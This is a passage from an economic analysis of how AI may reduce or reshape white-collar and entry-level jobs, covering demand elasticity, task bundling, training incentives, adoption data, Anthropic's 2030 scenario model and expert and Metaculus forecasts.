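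The formula also gives the last factor in the multiplication described earlier, the share of exposed work that turns into lost jobs. With 40% exposure and an elasticity of 0.5, about 23% of jobs are lost if AI does the exposed tasks entirely, so the share is about 56%. If AI halves the time those tasks take, the share is about 26%. At elasticities above 1, the share is negative, meaning the number of jobs increases.

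The elasticity matters more as AI improves. In Amodei's example of a job that is 90% automated, A is 10. Employment then falls by 68% if the elasticity is 0.5 but more than triples if it is 1.5. Bessen concludes that faster progress creates jobs faster if demand is elastic enough and people are still needed, which conflicts with the usual worry about speed.

### What the formula assumes

The price falls by the same percentage as labour time only if wages are the whole cost, AI is free and companies pass on all of the saving. Suppose instead that wages make up half the price and other costs stay the same. A 40% saving in labour then lowers the price by 20%. At an elasticity of 1.5, customers buy 40% more, but employment still falls by 16%. Avoiding job losses now takes an elasticity of about 2.3, rather than 1. People who cite the Jevons paradox to support optimism seldom make this adjustment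 for other costs.

The formula covers only one occupation. Customers who save money on bookkeeping may spend it on other things that people produce, so the economy as a whole can lose fewer jobs than bookkeeping does.

The formula also treats automation and augmentation the same. AI that does two-fifths of a bookkeeper's work and AI that makes her 67% faster at everything both raise A to 1.67, with the same effect on jobs. So an AI tool that only helps workers can still eliminate some of their jobs if demand is inelastic. Brynjolfsson and colleagues now write "complementary usage" instead of "augmentation", partly because growth economists already use "labour-augmenting" for any technology that multiplies what workers produce, whether or not it helps them keep their jobs. In the Brynjolfsson team's payroll data, employment of young workers has fallen mainly where people use AI to automate,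 so the distinction probably matters in practice, for reasons the formula leaves out.

One of those reasons is that AI may do the whole job without a worker. Bessen's equations assume that every extra unit of output takes some human labour, and he states that demand no longer affects employment once machines replace people completely. He thought this would be rare. Of 271 occupations in the 1950 US census, he found only one, elevator operator, whose disappearance by 2010 was largely due to automation. But he wrote in 2019 that AI "fails miserably" at many of the tasks people do, and that part of his argument is much weaker now.

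*Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) simulates a small labour market, with about 300 workers judging by its results, in which AI can fill whole positions. At an elasticity of 1.5, where the simple formula predicts more jobs, unemployment rises by 7.2 percentage points and about 22 fewer people work. Reduced hiring accounts for 13 of those lost jobs and layoffs for the rest. The increase in unemployment nearly disappears only at elasticities of 4 and 8, where it is 0.7 and 0.3 points. AI does about a third of the work in either case, but when companies can grow fast enough, it fills new positions instead of existing ones. The exact thresholds depend on how the simulation is set up, but the results are a good reason not to treat an elasticity just above 1 as safe for workers whom AI could replace entirely.

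### Would people buy more white-collar work?

The best long-run evidence on demand comes from manufacturing. Bessen estimates that the elasticity of demand for cotton cloth in the United States was 2.13 in 1810 and 0.02 in 1995. For steel it fell from 3.49 in 1860 to 0.16 in 1982, and for cars from 6.77 in 1910 to 0.15 in 2007. He calls these estimates very rough, but the fall is large in all three industries.

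His explanation is that people have many possible uses for a product and value some more than others. When cloth was expensive, most families bought little beyond basic clothing. As it became cheaper, they bought more clothes, and then curtains. Output per worker in cotton textiles rose nearly thirtyfold in the nineteenth century while consumption rose a hundredfold, so employment grew. Eventually people had about as much cloth as they wanted, and further gains in output per worker reduced employment. The broadwoven textile industry had over 300,000 production workers in 1958 and 16,000 in 2011, though imports explain part of the later decline.

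Bessen has no such estimates for law, accounting or consulting. The elasticity probably differs greatly between services, even those sold by the same firm. Many people who could use a lawyer go without because of the cost, so cheaper advice might attract many new customers. But a company that must have its accounts audited once a year won't buy a second audit if the price falls.

Several writers have argued that demand for professional work is elastic. According to Fortune (2026), Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, expects cheaper legal, consulting and financial services to increase the number of people working in those fields, in line with the Jevons paradox. Chang (2026), in *AI, Legal Labor, and the Jevons Paradox*, argues this in detail for lawyers, starting with the clients whom lower costs would bring in. Neither gives a measured elasticity. Maksymov (2026),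 in *The Jevons Paradox and Insatiable Humans*, offers a historical test, a fourfold increase in the number of US accountants. This shows that better tools need not shrink a profession, but the economy also grew and tax rules multiplied, so the increase can't be attributed to cheaper accounting alone.

Bessen's example of legal document searches is a little more relevant. Software took over much of the search for relevant documents in lawsuits, and the number of paralegals rose as its use spread. By contrast, del Rio-Chanona and colleagues report that demand on online freelancing platforms fell by 20–50% for skills that AI can easily replace, such as writing and translation. People presumably still want text now that it is nearly free, but they are getting it without hiring a writer, so demand for writers no longer follows demand for text.

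With evidence this thin, it makes sense to calculate job losses at several elasticities, say from 0.5 to 1.5, and to publish all the results, because a single figure would hide the uncertainty. For a 40% saving in time, the results range from a 23% loss of jobs to a 29% gain.

### Tasks that belong together

In most jobs the tasks depend on each other, and the slowest one limits the rest, but the simple case treats them as separate. If AI drafts a contract in seconds, the law firm still has to wait for a partner to talk to the client. The whole job can be done at most 1.67 times as fast if AI speeds up only the tasks that take two-fifths of the working time, however fast it does them.

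In *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, Imas explains a model by the economists Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb in which the dependence between a job's tasks can work in the employee's favour. The model is named after the O-ring, the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. It treats a job's output as the quality of all its tasks multiplied together, so one badly done task spoils the whole output. When AI takes over some tasks, the worker has more time for the others and does them better.

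For example, suppose a worker divides her day evenly between five tasks and does each at a quality of 1, so her output, the product of the five qualities, is also 1. AI then takes over two of the tasks at the same quality. She has two-thirds more time for each of the remaining three, and if quality rises in proportion to time, her output becomes 1.67 × 1.67 × 1.67, or about 4.6. Her output would still rise from 1 to 1.16 if AI did its two tasks half as well as she had, but it would fall to 0.74 if AI did them at a quality of 0.4.

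In most real jobs, extra time improves the work less than this. A report doesn't become twice as good because the analyst spent twice as long on it. But the model explains why workers whose jobs are partly automated may become more valuable and better paid. Employers won't necessarily want more of them, because that depends on demand for what they produce. In Imas's example, if ten workers can each make ten times as many calculators and customers want no more than before, nine of the workers lose their jobs.

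Imas adds that employers choose what to automate. A company has much more reason to spend $10 million automating a task if it is the last one that requires a worker than if 19 others remain. On this view, truck drivers, whose work is mostly driving, are in more danger than management consultants, although consultants have higher exposure scores. A reader commenting on the essay concluded that white-collar workers could become steadily more valuable as AI takes over one task after another, then suddenly lose their jobs when it takes over the last. If so, several years of stable employment would be weak evidence that a job is safe. Juniors also tend to do fewer kinds of work than their managers, which makes their position more like the truck driver's.

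In Silicon Continent's *The task is not the job*, the economist Luis Garicano replies directly to Amodei's prediction. He calls a job a strong bundle if separating its tasks would be expensive, and a weak bundle if not. Three things make a bundle stronger. Employers may not know in advance which tasks a customer will need, as when a routine service call turns into a difficult one. Doing one task may make a worker better at another, as when a radiologist who has talked to the patient reads the scan more accurately. Someone may also have to take responsibility for the whole result.

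A 2013 study by Frey and Osborne gave accountants a 94% probability of automation, yet the United States has 1.6 million accountants and auditors, and official projections show their number growing by 5% through 2034. The same projections show the number of bookkeeping and accounting clerks falling by 6%. Garicano argues that the two occupations differ because clerks record transactions, which is easy to separate from other tasks, while accountants interpret the law for a particular client and are responsible for the result.

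Garicano's other main example, travel agents, is less reassuring. Those who survived online booking moved upmarket, and average weekly earnings at travel agencies rose from 87% of the private-sector average in 2000 to 99% in 2025. But employment is more than 60% below its peak, so bundling protected the pay of those who stayed but did little to preserve the number of jobs. Garicano is right that Amodei's figure doesn't follow from the automation of tasks, but the features that make bundles strong are mostly found in senior work. A first-year auditor, for example, does not sign the audit. Garicano accepts that the disruption of junior careers is real.

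*Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market* (Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence on how the distribution of AI exposure across tasks affects jobs. Two occupations can have the same average exposure of 40% in different ways. In one, AI can do 40% of every task. In the other, it can do four out of ten tasks completely and none of the rest. Only workers in the second occupation have unaffected tasks to move their time to. An earlier version of the paper shows that, in its model, concentrated exposure helps workers more when they can easily shift effort between tasks.

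To test this, the researchers used résumés to identify the AI applications companies had developed and matched them to O*NET tasks. Companies that adopt AI differ from others in many ways, so the researchers used the fact that some had long recruited from universities that later produced many AI graduates, which made adopting AI cheaper for them. A one-standard-deviation increase in average exposure, a fairly typical difference between jobs, reduced an occupation's share of its company's workforce by about 14.5% over five years. A one-standard-deviation increase in concentration raised that share by about 7.5%.

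The overall effect on employment was small. Within companies, employment in highly exposed, well-paid occupations fell by about 3.1% relative to the least exposed, but faster growth at companies using AI slightly more than offset this. However, the data end in 2023, so they mostly cover older and narrower systems, such as models that forecast fraud. Language models can help with almost any task involving text, so exposure in office jobs is probably both higher and less concentrated, a combination that was worse for workers in these results.

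### Expert tasks, routine tasks and new tasks

David Autor and Neil Thompson of MIT ask whether AI takes over the expert part of a job or the tasks that support it. Their example, reported by MIT Sloan, is taxi drivers, who once had to know a city's streets thoroughly. Satellite navigation made that knowledge available to everyone, so people with little training could do the job. If a technology instead takes over supporting tasks, experts have more time for the work that requires their expertise.

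Pay and employment can then move in opposite directions. According to the theory summarised by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, when technology makes expert skills widely available, wages can fall while more people qualify for the work and employment expands. When technology removes the less expert tasks, the remaining specialists can earn more. Beginners might even do better if AI takes over the expert tasks rather than the less expert ones, since employers could hire people with less training, although at lower pay. Exposure scores can't distinguish these cases because the halving test treats both kinds of task alike.

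Automation can also create new tasks. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026) describes research showing that most people now work in occupations that did not exist in 1940. It also cites a study of US local labour markets by Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, in which each additional robot per thousand workers reduced the share of people in work by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42%. New work may come too late or in the wrong place for the people who lost their old work. The appearance of new occupations over eighty years is also weak evidence about what will happen within five years, and Amodei expects AI to be good at the new tasks too.

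Estimates of AI's effects are nevertheless biased towards job losses. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues know of no academic work that systematically predicts new occupations. O*NET lists the tasks people do today, so a researcher can count those that AI might take over but not the new ones it might create.

### Why juniors might fare worse

When juniors' pay is a small part of the price of a service, automating their work lowers the price only slightly, so demand may not grow enough to save their jobs. Suppose their pay accounts for 20% of the price of an audit, and AI saves 40% of their time but none of their seniors' time. The price then falls by only 8%. At an elasticity of 1.5, clients buy about 13% more audits, so the firm needs 13% more seniors but 32% fewer juniors. The same elasticity gave 29% more jobs when juniors' wages were the whole cost. For the firm to keep all its juniors, the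 elasticity would have to be above 6, which is close to Bessen's estimate for cars in 1910. These numbers are invented, and the price would fall further if AI also saved seniors' time, but the basic problem is realistic.

A more common explanation, suggested by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, is that AI is better at replacing codified knowledge, the kind found in textbooks and manuals, and complements the tacit knowledge people acquire through experience. Formal education consists largely of codified knowledge, so a language model has already learned from text much of what a new graduate knows. A senior colleague also knows from experience which client always pays late and which figures look wrong. On this account, AI takes over the easily checked work that used to justify hiring beginners and makes experienced staff more productive.

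This is a better reason to expect entry-level jobs to go first than Amodei's remarks about ability, because it is about experience. But models also learn from examples, so they could eventually acquire knowledge that nobody has written down. The argument also indicates only who is likely to be affected, not how many jobs will go.

Routine work also pays for training. The economist Gary Becker pointed out that companies are reluctant to teach general skills because a rival can hire the employee afterwards. Garicano, in Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem*, describes how law firms get round this by billing clients $400–600 an hour for a first-year associate's contract review, so the associate generates revenue while learning. Luis Rayo, an economist at Northwestern University's Kellogg School, told Kellogg Insight (2026) that an apprentice gets training and in return works for a while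 for less than the work is worth. If AI can review the contracts, the apprentice has less to offer in exchange for training.

*Training in the Age of AI* (Garicano and Rayo, 2025) models when this arrangement survives. The answer depends on the "expertise leverage ratio", which the 2026 version defines as the output of a fully trained worker divided by the output of a novice who knows just enough to outperform AI. If the ratio is above Euler's number (about 2.72), training juniors is at least as profitable as it was before AI. Below that threshold, the employer has less knowledge worth selling, training gets shorter, and further advances in AI can make the arrangement collapse.

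Suppose a trained lawyer produces $300 of value an hour and a novice who can just beat AI produces $100. The ratio is 3, and training is safe. If AI improves until a novice must produce $150 an hour to beat it, the ratio falls to 2 and training is at risk. But if the same improvement raises the trained lawyer's output to $450, the ratio is still 3. In the model, then, the survival of junior careers depends on whether AI raises the value of experts as fast as it raises the standard that beginners have to meet. Nobody has yet measured this across professions.

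Ide (2025), in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, models how automation affects learning across a whole economy. In the model, each novice works for one expert and acquires that expert's skill. Novices would pay to work for the best experts, but they have no savings and can't use knowledge as collateral for a loan. Their wages can't fall below zero, so they can offer only routine work. Automation makes that work less valuable, so the best experts take on fewer novices. Novices they turn away learn from less skilled mentors and later become less skilled mentors themselves.

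In this model, automation raises output at first but can slow later growth, even if the number of entry-level jobs doesn't change. Ide mentions anecdotal reports of graduates taking jobs at smaller firms that used to struggle to attract them, which would be consistent with the model. He also describes an opposing effect. If AI reduces the time needed to supervise each project, the best experts can run more projects and train more people. He thinks the early evidence fits the harmful effect better, but admits that data on who learns from whom are scarce. If he is right, some of the damage to young workers' careers won't show up in counts of lost jobs.

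Employers could also change what beginners do. *How AI Is Reconfiguring Work in India* (2026) outlines a career path for call centres in which workers start with simple calls, then progress to difficult calls, quality checks, designing the AI's conversations, and supervising. Juniors would learn by correcting AI instead of doing all the routine work themselves. The paper leaves open whether companies will pay for this or will hire fewer juniors and hope to find experienced staff elsewhere. Hiring fewer juniors is cheaper for each company as long as others keep training people.

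### Experiments in which novices gain most

Experiments on productivity seem to contradict the idea that AI favours experienced workers. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* summarises research in which an AI conversational assistant raised productivity by 15% on average, with the largest gains among less experienced and less skilled workers. If AI brings beginners closer to the level of experts, one might expect employers to hire more beginners.

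Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues classify a task as complex if it scores high on at least three of four features: the knowledge it requires, how unclear its goal is, how much it depends on other tasks and how much context it needs. In controlled experiments on simple tasks, novices and weaker performers usually gained most from AI. Results for complex tasks were mixed, with beginners gaining more in some studies and skilled workers in others. More than 70% of the experiments covered simple tasks, so the literature as a whole makes AI look more helpful to beginners than it may be in a typical professional job.

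A large productivity gain for novices can lead a company to hire more of them or fewer. Suppose a novice on a help desk resolves 20 enquiries a day and an experienced colleague resolves 30 for one and a half times the pay, so each enquiry costs the company the same whoever handles it. If AI raises the novice's output to 26 and leaves the colleague's unchanged, novices become cheaper per enquiry, and the company has a reason to hire them in place of experienced staff. But if novices already do all the work and the number of enquiries is fixed, the company needs 23% fewer novices. Which effect is larger depends on how easily novices can replace experienced workers and on whether better service brings in more customers.

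Another problem is that the experiments compare a novice who has AI with a novice who doesn't, whereas an employer deciding whether to hire wants to compare a novice who has AI with AI alone. If AI could have resolved 24 of those 26 enquiries by itself, the novice now adds two a day, compared with 20 before, even though the experiment recorded a 30% rise in productivity. If AI alone could have resolved only five, the novice adds 21, slightly more than before. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues warn that some of the gains may come from "passive pasting", in which people submit AI's output without changing it. In those cases the novice adds very little, and a large gain in the experiment may mean the job is at risk.

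Ide's earlier work with Eduard Talamàs could reconcile the experiments with worries about junior jobs. In their models, AI that cannot work autonomously mostly benefits the least knowledgeable workers, while autonomous AI mostly benefits the most knowledgeable. The experiments largely tested assistants that a person had to question and supervise. Agents that carry out a whole assignment are closer to autonomous AI, so the advantage novices gained from chatbots may not last as companies switch to agents.

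## Putting a date on the losses

AI eliminates a job by a particular year only if, by then, it can do the work, the employer has adopted it, and it costs less than employing a person. How many people are out of work that year also depends on how quickly those who lose their jobs find others. Anyone who forecasts losses by a date is forecasting all four, even if they mention only what AI will be able to do.

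Slow adoption alone can delay losses for years. Suppose AI can do 60% of the invented bookkeepers' work, but their employers use it for only a tenth of that. AI then does 6% of the work, so only about 6% of the jobs can go, even if clients buy no extra bookkeeping. Obsolete jobs also take time to disappear. A forecaster commenting on Metaculus' *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub*, a collection of public forecasts about AI and work, points out that the number of photo-processing workers took five years to halve, from 2010 to 2015, although their technology was nearly obsolete.

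### How quickly employers are adopting AI

The main official source is the Business Trends and Outlook Survey, in which the US Census Bureau asks businesses every two weeks whether they use AI. *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (U.S. Census Bureau, 2026) reports that 17–20% did from mid-December 2025 to early May 2026, and that 20–23% expected to within six months. TechInformed, covering a working paper from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, puts the share at just over 21% for the second quarter of 2026. *Dror Poleg’s Data Dashboard* has the newest data, up to 9 August, and shows that the share ranges from about a fifth of the smallest employers to more than a third of the largest.

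Businesses have become fairly good at predicting their own use of AI. In the third quarter of 2023, they expected the share using it to grow by more than a quarter in six months, but it grew by 14%. At the end of 2025, just over 20% expected to be using AI by the second quarter of 2026, and almost exactly that share were. Their recent answers therefore suggest a gradual rise through late 2026, though six-month expectations are little help in predicting AI use in 2030.

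Older figures from the same survey aren't comparable. Until November 2025 the Census Bureau asked about AI used in "producing goods or services", and since then it has asked about "any of its business functions", as the Federal Reserve (2026) notes. Joining the two series produces a jump that comes partly from the change in wording.

The choice of measure matters even more. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a Census Bureau working paper, finds that 18% of firms used AI around the turn of the year, or 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees, because the firms using AI were larger than average. Individuals report more use than firms do. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, cites a survey in which about 41% of people used generative AI for work in November 2025. But 15% of workers used AI daily in May 2026, according to Metaculus.

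A forecast of job losses needs the share of work that AI does, and none of these figures measures that. A company counts as an adopter even if only one department uses a chatbot to summarise its meetings. In the closest published forecast, made before November 2025, a panel of experts expected generative AI to assist with 4% of US work hours in 2025, 8% in 2027 and 18% in 2030, according to Manifold's *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2030?*. Most of those AI-assisted hours would still need a worker.

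### Anthropic's model of 2030

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) combines capability, adoption, cost and the search for new jobs in one model of the US economy. Anthropic published the paper in September, and it is the source of the headline about AI wiping out one in five white-collar jobs.

The model divides the economy into single pieces of work, such as one contract review. Either labour or capital does each piece, whichever is cheaper, and capital includes AI and the computers it runs on. If many companies automate at once, capital becomes more expensive. A company would give a piece of work back to a person if the cost of capital rose, relative to wages, by more than automation had originally saved.

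Korinek and colleagues set the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 0.5, so when a task becomes 10% cheaper, customers buy about 5% more of it. This number plays the same role as the demand elasticity in Bessen's formula. If AI makes a worker 57% faster at a task, the task needs only about 80% as many workers (1.57 to the power of −0.5).

With an elasticity below 1, AI can reduce white-collar employment in this model but can't increase it. Korinek and colleagues cite estimates both below and above 1, so the direction of the result is partly assumed. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* acknowledges that some of the economists who reviewed the paper questioned whether exposed occupations will shrink at all.

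Workers belong to one of two groups. The first is cognitive occupations, the white-collar jobs in the headcounts above, which employ 62.4% of workers and are the only jobs whose tasks AI affects. The second is everyone else, from electricians to waiters. When employers need fewer cognitive workers, they first stop replacing those who leave, then make the remaining cuts through layoffs. Laid-off workers look for jobs in both groups but are less likely to find one outside their own.

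Five inputs describe AI, and two describe the frictions that delay new jobs. The values below are for the start of 2030, four months before Amodei's five-year window ends.

| Input | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach: share of all tasks that AI affects | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Adoption: share of that work done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain on work done with AI | 35% | 57% | 123% |
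| Share of AI use that automates | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New tasks for people per task automated | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Friction: effectiveness of looking for work in the other group | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Friction: share of unfilled need that growing occupations advertise each month | 10% | 25% | 50% |

All three scenarios start in mid-2026 with a reach of 14% and adoption of 10%. The 14% is the average of Massenkoff and McCrory's observed exposure, so it depends on what people use Claude for. Korinek and colleagues set adoption at 10%, well below the share of firms using AI, because adopters use it for few of their tasks. Multiplying the two puts the share of the economy's work done with AI at 1.4%. By 2030 that share grows to 4%, 12% or 30%, depending on the scenario. The extreme scenario therefore requires a more than twentyfold increase in three and a half years.

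The search figure of 0.17 comes from past data, in which about one in seven unemployed people who found a job changed group. The lower values are assumptions, based on the idea that changing occupation gets harder when many people try it at once. The difference between clerks and managers is some evidence for them. Among unemployed people who found jobs, 28% of sales and office workers left cognitive work, compared with 10% of managers and professionals.

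### The results for 2030

| Outcome at the start of 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of cognitive work done with AI | 6% | 19% | 48% |
| Cognitive employment since mid-2026 | −0.5% | −3.9% | −21.5% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Cognitive pay, compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
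| Other pay, compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |

The United States has about 100 million white-collar workers, so the extreme scenario means the loss of roughly 20 million cognitive jobs, and the substantial one about 4 million. In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work, but fewer than a quarter of the jobs are lost because the economy is a third larger, which increases demand for the cognitive work that people still do. For each percentage point of cognitive work done with AI, cognitive employment falls by about 0.45% in the extreme scenario, 0.2% in the substantial one and less than 0.1% in the modest one. Applying one scenario's rate to another can easily make a forecast wrong by a factor of two or more.

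In the substantial scenario, 2.5% of all workers lose cognitive jobs. By 2030, according to Anthropic's interactive version, 1.8% of all workers have moved to non-cognitive work and 0.7% still need to. In the extreme scenario, the lost cognitive jobs amount to about 13% of the labour force and unemployment rises by about eight percentage points, so most of the displaced workers are still looking for work.

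### Which inputs drive the losses

Korinek and colleagues give an exact solution for the level that cognitive employment moves towards, assuming that workers can eventually change groups freely and earn the same wage in both. In words rather than symbols, it has three steps:

*share of AI-assisted work that no longer needs people = 1 − (new tasks × automated share) − (augmented share × A^−0.5)*

*rise in other jobs = 1 ÷ (1 − reach × adoption × that share) − 1*

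*fall in cognitive jobs = 0.6 × rise in other jobs*

A is again output per worker, but here it covers only tasks done with AI. The 0.6 is the ratio of other workers to cognitive workers. In the extreme scenario, A is 2.23, so the first line gives 1 − 0 − (0.1 × 0.67), or 0.93. Reach times adoption is 0.30, so other jobs rise by 39% and cognitive jobs eventually fall by 23%.

The same formula shows how much each input contributes. The table starts with the substantial scenario and replaces some of its values with extreme ones.

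| Inputs changed to their extreme values | Eventual fall in cognitive jobs |
|---|---|
| None | 4.8% |
| Productivity gain | 5.1% |
| Automated share | 5.5% |
| New tasks | 6.4% |
| Adoption | 7.5% |
| Reach | 8.4% |
| Reach and adoption | 13.6% |
| All five | 23.4% |

Reach (how much work AI will be able to do) and adoption (how much of that work employers will hand over) matter most because they multiply each other. The productivity gain, such as whether AI makes people 50% or 120% faster, matters greatly for GDP but hardly affects the number of jobs. A forecaster with limited time should therefore focus on estimating reach and adoption.

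The formula gives only the eventual level of employment. How much of the fall happens by 2030 depends heavily on wages, and this is where the headline figure is least secure. If cognitive workers quickly accept lower pay, employers keep most of them. Korinek and colleagues assume that half of the gap between actual pay and the pay that would keep everyone employed remains after a year. They admit that economists have no agreed value for this. In the extreme scenario, the results for other values are:

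| Share of the pay gap left after a year | Cognitive employment | Cognitive pay, compared with no AI | Cognitive unemployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1.3% | −42.2% | 2.6% |
| 50% | −21.5% | −11.5% | 17.9% |
| 75% | −25.9% | −2.9% | 21.7% |
| 90% | −28.5% | +2.8% | 24.0% |

So with the same AI, the loss of cognitive jobs could be anywhere from about 1% to 29%, which means nobody can calculate the number of lost jobs from AI's abilities and adoption alone. In the first row, workers would keep their jobs but at little more than half the pay.

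The pay assumption may be wrong for beginners. Korinek and colleagues cite research that found employers rarely cut the pay of existing staff, while the wages of new hires move almost one for one with productivity. If that applies to graduates, some of the damage could appear as lower starting salaries rather than fewer jobs.

The other important assumption about money is how easily the economy can add capital. In the extreme scenario, average pay ends up between 9% below and 30% above its level without AI depending on this assumption alone, but the eventual fall in cognitive jobs stays the same.

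### What 10,980 adults expect

Korinek and colleagues also surveyed 10,980 US adults in August 2026, through the polling company Morning Consult. They asked when AI would match a skilled professional at each of eight tasks, from writing routine emails to making a Nobel-level discovery. Other questions covered how much people would use AI at work, how much time it would save, whether it would work alone, and how long a worker displaced by AI would need to find a job in a new occupation.

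About a quarter of respondents think AI can already build and maintain a software product. By 2030, 52% expect it to be able to run a small online business with no employees, and 39% expect it to make a Nobel-level discovery. Another 40% think it will never make one. The median respondent expects AI to manage six of the eight tasks by 2030. The median respondent also expects people to use AI for 40% of what it can do, and displaced workers to take about eight months to find new jobs. About 30% expect AI to save no time even on tasks that suit it, while 49% expect it to cut the time by at least half.

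The researchers then ran the model separately on the answers of each of the 3,259 people who had answered all five questions about 2030. They left the model's other assumptions unchanged, including the elasticity of 0.5. The median result is a 4.2% fall in cognitive employment and 4.6% unemployment, close to the substantial scenario. About 10% of respondents gave answers in line with the extreme scenario. Nobody asked these people how many jobs would disappear, so it would be wrong to report that the public expects a 4% loss.

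The wording of the capability question also matters a great deal. Based on the eight tasks, the median worker in a cognitive occupation expects AI to be able to do 71% of knowledge work by 2030. When asked about their own working hours, the same group gives a median of 27%. Using 27% for all cognitive work would put AI's reach at about 17% of the economy's tasks, which is below even the modest scenario. People may underestimate how replaceable their own work is, or they may know about parts of it that the eight tasks leave out. Either way, the match with the substantial scenario depends on which question the researchers used.

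### What the model leaves out

Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to the scenarios and do not present them as predictions. Some reviewers thought the extreme scenario should be read as a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one understated what was already visible in the data. Anthropic sells the technology, but the paper lists every input, so readers can replace any value they distrust and see what changes.

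The model understates the losses because it leaves out recessions, financial crises, the further layoffs caused when laid-off workers cut their spending, and rapid progress by robots in physical work. But it could overstate the unemployment rate, because it assumes the labour force grows at a fixed rate with or without AI. People who retired early or went back to college because of AI would lower that rate, though not the number of lost jobs.

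For entry-level work, the model's main limitation is that it does not include age or seniority. All workers in a group are the same, and people entering the labour force join the two groups and the unemployed in proportion to their size, so the model gives no entry-level figure. The 17.9% is not an unemployment rate for graduates, and the 21.5% is not comparable with Amodei's "half", which describes different jobs.

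The losses could fall much more heavily on beginners. In normal times, about 0.63% of the model's cognitive workers quit each month, or roughly 23% over three and a half years. If the cuts were spread evenly over that period, employers could reduce cognitive employment by a fifth without dismissing anyone, by not replacing people who leave. People looking for a first job would then bear most of the loss. In the extreme scenario, the cuts come too late and too fast for that, and employers also lay off many people.

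Almost all of the difference between the three scenarios appears after 2027, so national employment figures for 2026 can't show which one is happening. Korinek told Axios, in *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy*, that the next year or two will show how quickly capabilities, adoption and productivity are growing.

### What economists and forecasters predict

Other researchers ask people to predict the outcome directly. Some of the panels below were asked about white-collar work at all ages or about recent graduates, but none was asked about entry-level white-collar employment.

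In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), Karger, Kuusela and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, along with AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", who have a record of unusually accurate predictions. One question was what share of the labour force would work in business and analytical occupations, a much narrower group than the cognitive occupations in Anthropic's model. Business and analytical occupations made up 20.4% of the labour force in 2025, and the economists' median forecast was 21.0% for 2030 and 22.0% for 2050.

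The economists also made forecasts for a "rapid" scenario, in which by 2030 AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks and matches them on cost and reliability. On average they gave this a 14% chance. Even in that scenario, their median forecast for the white-collar share stayed at 20–21%. Morningstar's *AI Isn't the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect* gives the same economists' median forecast of unemployment in 2030 as 5–6% in every scenario, about half the rate in Anthropic's extreme case.

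Part of the difference is that these economists expect people to leave the labour force. Their median forecast for the share of adults in the labour force in 2030 is about two percentage points lower with rapid AI progress than with slow progress, a difference of around 6 million people. When the medians for the rapid scenario are combined, the white-collar share of the adult population falls by roughly 3–7% from its 2025 level, still far less than a fifth. The larger reason is that the economists expect adoption to be slow. They pointed out that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to change the economy, and some expected shortages of energy, chips and data centres.

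These forecasts deserve some caution. Only 121 of the 4,866 experts invited are in the final sample, and the economists among them were younger and less cited than the economists invited. Reweighting for experience and region made little difference, however. The survey also closed in February 2026, though faster AI progress since then might not change the economists' minds much. Karger and colleagues found that experts disagree mainly about what very capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how soon it will arrive.

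*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes a similar project that surveys experts every month and produced the forecast of work hours above. Its median expert predicted that white-collar employment would grow by 2% by 2030, according to Wladawsky-Berger (2025). The average expert gave only a 23% chance that AI would progress as rapidly by 2030 as some industry leaders predict, so the experts probably had slower progress mostly in mind when they forecast employment.

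The forecasts closest to entry-level work are on Metaculus, where anyone can make predictions and the site combines them into a median that favours recent ones. One question is Metaculus' *What will the unemployment rate among new graduates be* in 2027, 2030 and 2035. For comparison, Harrington (2026), in *The job market outlook for recent graduates*, gives a 2025 rate of 5.6% for graduates aged 22–27 and 4.2% for all workers. These are the medians on 5 December 2026 from Metaculus' *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub*, with the range that contains the middle half of the combined forecast:

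| Question | 2027 | 2030 | 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment rate among new graduates | 7.9% (6.0 to 10.1) | 9.5% (7.1 to 11.7) | 10.5% (7.9 to 13.6) |
| Underemployment rate among new graduates | 45% (42 to 49) | 48% (43 to 52) | 56% (47 to 64) |
| Software developers employed, compared with 2025 | −1% (−6 to +3) | −7% (−22 to +5) | −10% (−32 to +5) |
| Financial specialists employed, compared with 2025 | −0.4% (−5 to +3) | −3% (−14 to +4) | −10% (−27 to +4) |

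Underemployed graduates have jobs that don't normally require a degree. Together, the two graduate medians imply that the share of new graduates in the labour force with graduate-level jobs would fall from about 50% in 2027 to 47% in 2030 and 40% in 2035. On these forecasts, most of the damage to graduates' careers comes after Amodei's deadline, and much of it is worse jobs rather than unemployment.

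Not all of this is due to AI. One factor listed with the question is that graduate unemployment had already been rising since 2018. Metaculus also asks what would happen to total US employment if AI stopped improving on benchmarks. The median forecast for 2030 is 0.9% above the 2025 level under that condition and 0.9% below it otherwise. So the forecasters attribute a difference of just under two percentage points to further AI progress, though slightly different groups of people answered the two questions.

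Each of these medians comes from only 34 to 63 people, and the ranges are wide. For software developers in 2030, the middle half of the forecast runs from a loss of more than a fifth to a small gain. Economists also disagree about this occupation. When the Indeed Hiring Lab asked a panel of them where AI would cause the largest job losses and gains over the next year, software development appeared on both lists.

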